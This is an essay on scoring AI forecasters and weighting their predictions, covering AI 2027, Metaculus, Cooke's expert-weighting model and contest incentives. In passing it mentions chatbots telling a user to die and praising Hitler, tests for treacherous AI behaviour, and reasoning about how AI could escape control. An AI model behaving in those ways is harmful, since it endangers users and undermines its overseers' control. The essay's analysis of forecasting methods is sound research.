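The forecasters weren't very accurate, however far ahead they were predicting. They averaged 0.70 on a version of the log score where higher is better and treating every value as equally likely earns zero, compared with 2.17 for numerical questions across the site. A Metaculus employee objected that the comparison was unfair because many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before resolution, which is unusual there. Metaculus had already published a review of 152 AI questions, in which the community's forecasts beat simple baselines on two measures where lower is better. Their average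 Brier score was 0.207, against 0.25 for always saying 50%, and their average CRPS was 0.096, against 0.172 for treating all values as equally likely.

Forecasters' tendency to underestimate AI progress on benchmarks looks fairly real, rather than a statistical accident. An analysis in 2021 found weak evidence of the opposite error, that forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. Since then, forecasters have underestimated benchmarks again in the 2022 tournament and on the monthly panel. The bias isn't universal, though. In a survey about 2025, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but the best score was 81%.

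When people answered also matters. Epoch AI found that the survey forecast FrontierMath scores well, but *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that some respondents answered before OpenAI announced a score of 24% for its o3 model. These early respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025 had been exceeded by the end of 2024. Later respondents gave much higher forecasts.

### What informal grades leave open

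Most of these grades would change if the forecasters had stated probabilities. Amodei's forecast about code gets a Brier score of 0.81 if he was 90% confident and 0.09 if he was 30% confident. Redwood Research raises the same problem about Anthropic's forecast for early 2027, since only some of the company's statements sound like a probability above 50%. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by scoring ten predictions with stated probabilities. One gave an 80% chance that, at the end of 2026, AI would still be unable to play a game such as Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. AI had apparently managed it by June, so the Brier score is 0.64.

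Graders usually know what happened before they decide what a forecast meant. This favours vague claims, which are easier to match to the outcome afterwards. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave several passages of *AI 2027* verdicts such as "seems fairly accurate", but admitted that one passage was already true when they published it. Such a passage should earn no credit, because it took no foresight to write.

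Forecasters who grade themselves know best what they meant, but they also have the strongest reason to be generous. In the February grading of *AI 2027*, the item on how much AI speeds up research scored only 17%. One of the scenario's authors said in a comment on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the graders had changed their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the story. That is honest, but it means that the item partly measures the graders' change of mind. Allies can be generous too. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, wrote of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay that "He got it all right", before listing exceptions.

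Independent graders help, but they disagree. The AI-2027 scenario projected that AI would reach a certain computer-use score in August 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, found that AI reached it on October 3, on a slightly different version of the test. Two reviews of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* mark him wrong for expecting open models to fall behind, because Chinese open models are only about three to six months behind the leaders. But in *How did Leo do?*, readers dispute that verdict, with arguments on both sides.

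Published rules make such disputes easier to follow. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that ends with predictions for the next year, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 graded forecasts. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half. Readers can see all the misses, so they can decide which figure to use.

Scenarios need a different standard from single predictions. If a scenario has 20 independent details and each is 70% likely, the chance that all of them come true is less than 0.1%, and the author should expect six misses. Some misses are therefore not a reason to dismiss the scenario, and the 14 hits are impressive only if an ordinary well-informed person would have got fewer.

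People also remember the stories that came true. Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 essay for a workshop where participants wrote future histories, and his is famous largely because it turned out well. To judge the method, we would need to grade all the others. He remembers the whole field in the same way when he recalls that DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg was predicting in the 2000s that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. He mentions people who were too optimistic, including Amodei, but says they are far outnumbered by those who dismissed AGI as science fiction, which may be right, though nobody has counted.

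### From capabilities to danger

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should make her trust the frightening parts of *AI 2027*. He answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He said the 2021 essay covers the steps from text predictors to chatbots to agents. *AI 2027* covers more and larger changes in less time, so he said it is probably harder to get right.

A forecast of catastrophe from AI has at least two parts, the probability that very powerful AI arrives and the probability that it causes a catastrophe if it does. Suppose a reader gives 30% to superhuman AI by 2035 and 10% to catastrophe if it arrives, for a total of 3%. If she raises the first figure to 80% because of Kokotajlo's record, the total becomes 8%. To reach 40%, she would also have to raise the second figure to 50%, and his correct predictions about chatbots and agents give her little reason to do that.

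The same reasoning applies to sceptics. Those who dismissed the danger because they thought AI would never be good at mathematics relied on a claim that has proved false, but those who expected powerful AI and thought people could control it have not yet been proved wrong.

Kokotajlo can reply that the two parts aren't completely separate. He got the technology right by reasoning about what developers would naturally do next, and he uses similar reasoning about how AI could escape control. He also says that "sensible moderates keep getting wrecked" in forecasts about AI. Collier agreed about the moderates' record but answered that, at almost any moment in history, people would have been right to predict that they weren't about to experience an Industrial Revolution.

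Only a few claims in his record bear directly on danger, and they point in different directions. The 2021 essay predicted that researchers would set traps to see whether AIs would behave treacherously, then argue about the confusing results. Collier says this happened often in 2025. The main harm in the essay, mass propaganda, was his clearest miss. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 widely used AI would no longer produce unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when one chatbot told a user to die. Its authors now list as a possible counterexample the "MechaHitler" episode of 2025, in which the chatbot Grok praised Hitler, though users had partly prompted it. If that episode counts, the forecast was too optimistic about safety in the short run.

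## Turning scores into weights

If Kokotajlo had stated probabilities in 2021, a reader could use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much his record should count towards his next forecast. The reader starts by giving each forecaster a weight, the probability that this forecaster's view of the subject is the right one to rely on. After each result, she multiplies every weight by the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 100%.

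New weight ∝ old weight × probability given to what happened

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Ruth gave a 7% probability to the five-year period in which the event happened, and Omar gave it 10%. If they started with equal weights, Ruth now has 0.7 times Omar's weight, so she has 41% of their combined weight and he has 59%. Ten results like this one, treated as independent, would leave her with 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, times his weight.

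Because the log score uses the same probability, the listener needs only each forecaster's total log score and starting weight to calculate the new weights. She then uses these weights to average the next forecasts. If Ruth gives a new event 60% and Omar gives it 20%, the weighted average is 36% after one such result and 21% after ten.

The rule assumes that one of the forecasters is right, and it can give badly wrong forecasts when none of them is. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, imagine two experts, one who says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and one who says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have equal weights and their average forecast is 50%. One extra head gives the first expert four times the weight of the second and moves the average to 68%. If 100 tosses give 52 heads and 48 tails,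 the first expert has 256 times the weight of the second and the average is almost 80%, although the coin is probably close to fair. Including a simple baseline among the forecasters fixes this. A third expert who always said 50% would get nearly all the weight.

### Ten questions, one trend

The figure of 0.03 is correct only if each of the ten results was independent evidence. The listener should multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to all ten results together. Suppose the questions concern ten AI benchmarks, and all ten scores will jump if one trend continues, while none will if it stops. Ruth's probability for all ten jumps is then the same 7% she gave for one, and Omar's is the same 10%. The ten results therefore leave Ruth with 0.7 times Omar's weight, the same as one result would.

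Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues prove a general version of this point in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021). If the questions in a contest may be copies of one another, no rule for choosing the winner can reliably find the best forecaster, however many questions the organisers ask.

Most real questions overlap only partly. Survey statisticians have a formula for similar cases, which a scorer can borrow as a rule of thumb. If *n* questions have an average correlation of *r* with one another, they are worth about this many independent ones:

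Effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation between questions | Ten questions count as | Ruth's weight relative to Omar's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.68 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 between questions removes most of the evidence. The four AI results from the 2022 tournament would favour the experts by 65 to 1 if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.8, they count as 1.2 independent questions and favour the experts by 3.4 to 1.

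Organisers can look for overlap between questions in advance by asking forecasters how likely two results are to happen together. A forecaster who gives each result 10%, and gives 9% to both happening, thinks of them as almost the same event.

### How many answers it takes

It takes many questions to detect a small difference in skill. Suppose many unrelated events each have a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is better by only 0.01 per question, and luck typically moves the gap on a single question by about nine times that much. She would need about 340 questions for her expected lead to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Against a rival who always says 50%, she would need 84 questions.

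Tournament organisers have settled on similar numbers. Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend that those with enough money and time start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and pick the top 2%.

*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) measured how well past accuracy predicts later accuracy, using two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting competition run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. For each season, it compared people's accuracy on the half of the questions that resolved first with their accuracy on the other half. The ranges in the table cover three ways of measuring accuracy.

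| Forecasters | Average questions answered per person | Correlation between earlier and later accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 326 volunteers, 2018 | 14 | 0.36–0.40 |
| 547 paid online workers, 2019 | 55 | 0.54–0.66 |

Skill was therefore real and lasting, but a short record was a weak measure of it. The paid workers' longer records probably explain part of the difference between the seasons. In the Good Judgment Project, people's ranks in one season correlated at only 0.37 to 0.44 with their ranks in the next, according to Atanasov and Himmelstein. Among traders in the project's prediction markets, the correlation was about 0.2.

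Until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made predicted later accuracy better than the volunteer's score did. The scoring method also mattered. After 80 questions had resolved, a model that used simple average accuracy, along with activity and background, explained 34% of the differences between volunteers on the remaining questions. This rose to 57% with a model that adjusted for forecasts getting easier as the answer approaches and gave more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from bad ones.

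These numbers are discouraging for anyone who wants to weight public forecasters of AI, most of whom have only a handful of resolved predictions. A few results can still be enough to separate forecasters who disagreed sharply. If one gave an event a 60% chance and another gave it 2%, and the event happened, their relative weights would shift by 30 to 1 in favor of the first. But this requires forecasters to state their probabilities beforehand, and anyone weighting them still has to ask whether the next result depends on the same trend.

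### Performance weights against equal weights

The simplest alternative is to weight everyone equally. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* compares the two approaches on questions that weren't used to set the weights. The table shows average Brier scores, which range from 0 to 2, where lower is better.

| Season | Equal weights | Weights based on past accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018, volunteers | 0.271 | 0.238–0.251 |
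| 2019, paid workers | 0.339 | 0.323–0.324 |

Weighting by performance reduced the error by 7–12% in the first season and by about 5% in the second. Any reasonable measure of skill provided most of the benefit, and elaborate measures added little. In 2018, weights based only on background information, such as reasoning-test scores and education, did as well as weights based on past accuracy.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for weighting small panels of experts without a long tournament. In his classical model, experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst has or will soon get. For each quantity, they give a middle value and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The analyst scores how well the true answers fit the ranges and how narrow the ranges are, then multiplies the two scores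 to get each expert's weight. Experts whose ranges fit too poorly usually get no weight.

Researchers rarely learn the answers to the questions that matter, so they test the method on the calibration questions. They set the weights using 80% of those questions and score the combined forecast on the rest. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42 of them.

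That is strong evidence that the method improves its own combined score, but the improvement came from narrower ranges. The answers fit the ranges slightly less well with performance weights than with equal weights, with average scores of 0.43 and 0.54 respectively. A planner who worries more about false confidence than vagueness could reasonably still choose equal weights.

Most of the improvement in single-number predictions also came from combining the experts' full ranges rather than from weighting the experts by performance. The usual shortcut is to average the experts' middle values. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle values was 533, and the truth was 200. Combining their full ranges, with or without performance weights, gave a middle value close to 200. Across all the studies,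 the shortcut's typical error was 1.46 times that of equally weighted ranges and 1.65 times that of performance-weighted ranges. Performance weights therefore cut the error by only about 12% compared with equal weights.

The weights can also be very unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights with every possible set of 13 questions. Only eight experts ever received weight, and for seven of them it ranged from none of the total to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out. The researchers acknowledge that such tests support the method but not any particular set of weights.

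To test whether the experts differed only by luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. In 42 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average accuracy was above the median of the shuffled results, compared with about 25 panels expected by luck alone. The researchers estimate that experts might differ only by luck in about a fifth of the panels, where equal weights would lose nothing.

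Earlier tests gave mixed results. In one, performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Colson and Cooke object that this test left out one question at a time, which is unfair to performance weights. In the coin example, leaving out a tail gives the expert who favours heads four times the weight, and the weights are then tested on that tail. The objection is sound, though Cooke is defending his own method. He and his colleagues have published their data, so critics can check the results.

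Reputation is a poor substitute for any of these scores. In *On the performance of social network and likelihood-based expert weighting schemes*, Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang conclude that weighting experts by their social networks is no alternative to weighting them by performance.

Equal weights are therefore a sensible starting point, and a listener can adjust them as the forecasters' records grow. An organiser could apply Cooke's method to AI forecasters now by asking them about test results that exist but aren't yet public. The answers would show who understands current systems and admits uncertainty about them, but they would be weak evidence of who can predict the consequences of much more powerful ones.

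### Prizes for first place

All these weights assume that forecasters report what they believe. Proper scoring rules encourage this only if forecasters care about their own scores. A forecaster who cares only about coming first has a reason to exaggerate.

Witkowski and colleagues describe a contest between two forecasters who believe an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report what they believe, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Exaggerating quadruples her estimated chance of winning but worsens her expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.18. If the event happens, a listener who applies the Bayesian rule will give her more weight than her rival because she reported 95% rather than the 80% she believed.

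Some contestants do think this way. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a college basketball prediction contest on the data-science site Kaggle. He told Kaggle that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, and then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. The Good Judgment Project gave the top 2% of its forecasters superforecaster status and travel to a conference, so its forecasters had some of the same incentive. The incentive doesn't show that they exaggerated their forecasts, and superforecasters' later accuracy suggests that most hadn't won by gambling.

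Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule without an element of chance can always make honesty the best strategy in a contest with one prize. Their solution is a lottery. All *n* contestants start with an equal chance, which rises or falls with their score compared with the average of the others:

Chance of winning = 1/*n* + (own score − average score of the others)/*n*

Here the score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. In the example, the first forecaster thinks she has a 50.5% chance of winning if she says 80% and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%, so honestly saying 80% gives her the better chance. But the better forecaster often loses. With many questions, the organisers can hold one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster then becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows, but only if the questions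 are independent, which questions about AI progress mostly aren't. Paying everyone according to their score, as the monthly AI panel does, avoids the problem if the organisers can afford it.

Public forecasters compete for attention, which goes mostly to bold predictions that came true. Forecasters who want attention therefore do best by claiming more certainty than they have. A record of such claims is a poor basis for weights, even if the latest one came true.

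### Separate weights for whether, when and what follows

A listener who gives each forecaster a single weight loses the information gained by scoring direction and timing separately. Ruth led Omar by 3.3 to 1 on whether the event would happen by the last date, and he led her by 4.7 to 1 on when it would happen. The listener could instead keep separate weights for whether events happen, when they happen if they do, and what follows from them. Ruth would then have 77% of the weight on whether events happen, and Omar would have 82% on when.

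Suppose Ruth and Omar now forecast a new event. Ruth gives it a 95% chance of happening by 2060 and, if it does, an 80% chance of coming by 2050. Omar's figures are 40% and 30%.

| | One weight each | Separate weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Happens by 2060 | 63% | 82% |
| Happens by 2050 | 38% | 32% |

With separate weights, the listener becomes more confident that the event will happen and expects it to happen later. One past result is far too little to justify weights this uneven, but the calculation would be the same with a long record.

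To test the proposal, a researcher could set both kinds of weights using the earlier half of a tournament's results, then compare the log scores of the combined forecasts on the later half. Separate weights should score better if people who are good at direction are often not good at timing. If the same people are good at both, a single weight should score better, because splitting the record means basing each weight on fewer results. As with deadlines, the researcher should fix the categories in advance.

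Some evidence already supports giving forecasters separate weights by subject. In the 2022 tournament, experts forecast AI better than superforecasters did but climate technology worse, and a single weight would have hidden both differences. Proliferation specialists beat other forecasters on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Neither result shows that direction and timing are separate skills.

### When the record covers only half of the forecast

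The case for separate weights is clearest for forecasts of catastrophe from advanced AI by a certain date, which have two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(advanced AI by that date) × P(catastrophe, given that it arrives)

Suppose Nadia gives the first factor 80% and the second 30%, which multiply to 24%. Leo gives them 20% and 1%, which multiply to 0.2%. A listener who trusts them equally on each factor averages the first to 50% and the second to 15.5%, and gets a product of 7.8%. Many questions about AI progress then resolve, and the results favour Nadia by 9 to 1. The listener's estimate for the first factor rises to 74%. Nothing has tested the second, so it stays at 15.5%, and the product rises to 11%. Even if the results had led the listener to adopt Nadia's 80% for the first factor, the product would have reached only 12%.

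If the listener also applies Nadia's lead to the second factor, the total becomes 20%. Almost half of that rests on the assumption that someone who is good at predicting benchmark scores is equally good at predicting whether people can control what they build. The same assumption can also make a danger look negligible. If the results had favoured Leo by 9 to 1, the total would be 4% with separate weights and 1% with his lead applied to both factors.

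The main objection is that separate weights discard evidence about general judgment. People who forecast well on one subject tend to forecast well on others, and a one-hour test of reasoning and forecasting predicts accuracy across many kinds of events. Atanasov and Himmelstein report correlations from Tetlock's study of political experts. Experts' calibration on short-range questions had a correlation of 0.53 with their calibration on longer-range ones, and the correlation between questions inside and outside their specialty was 0.39. The correlations for their ability to tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't were 0.44 and 0.31, in the same order. Luck lowers all such correlations, so the underlying skills are probably more strongly correlated.

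The objection is right that the listener shouldn't ignore Nadia's record completely when considering the second factor. But the correlations are well below 1, and a forecast about the consequences of advanced AI differs from a forecast of next year's benchmark scores in subject and time range. If an expert's calibration is two standard deviations above average, a correlation of 0.39 suggests that it will be about 0.8 standard deviations above average outside her specialty. If moving to a longer range multiplies that advantage by 0.53, about 0.4 remains. Tetlock's longer range was only a few years.

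The listener can therefore carry over part of the lead by raising the 9 to 1 ratio to a power *k* between 0 and 1. A *k* of 0 keeps the weights separate, and a *k* of 1 carries over the whole lead.

| *k* | Lead on the second factor | P(catastrophe) if Nadia has the better record | P(catastrophe) if Leo does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | 11% | 4.0% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 to 1 | 14% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 3 to 1 | 17% | 2.1% |
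| 1 | 9 to 1 | 20% | 1.0% |

The value of *k* shouldn't depend on which forecaster the listener already agrees with. In the 2022 tournament, the choice of *k* would hardly have changed the average estimate of the risk, because the most accurate participants were about as worried as the rest.

Researchers could estimate *k* from questions about what AI can do and what happens as a result. The monthly panel includes both kinds of question, so they could check whether the members who best predict AI test scores also best predict the effects on jobs and economic growth. Hinton's forecasts about radiology were better on scans than on jobs, which suggests that a forecaster can be good at predicting abilities but worse at predicting their effects. One person's record isn't enough to determine *k*, and forecasts about jobs are still very different from forecasts about catastrophe. But job forecasts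 would at least test how well people predict the consequences of a new ability, which benchmark forecasts don't test.
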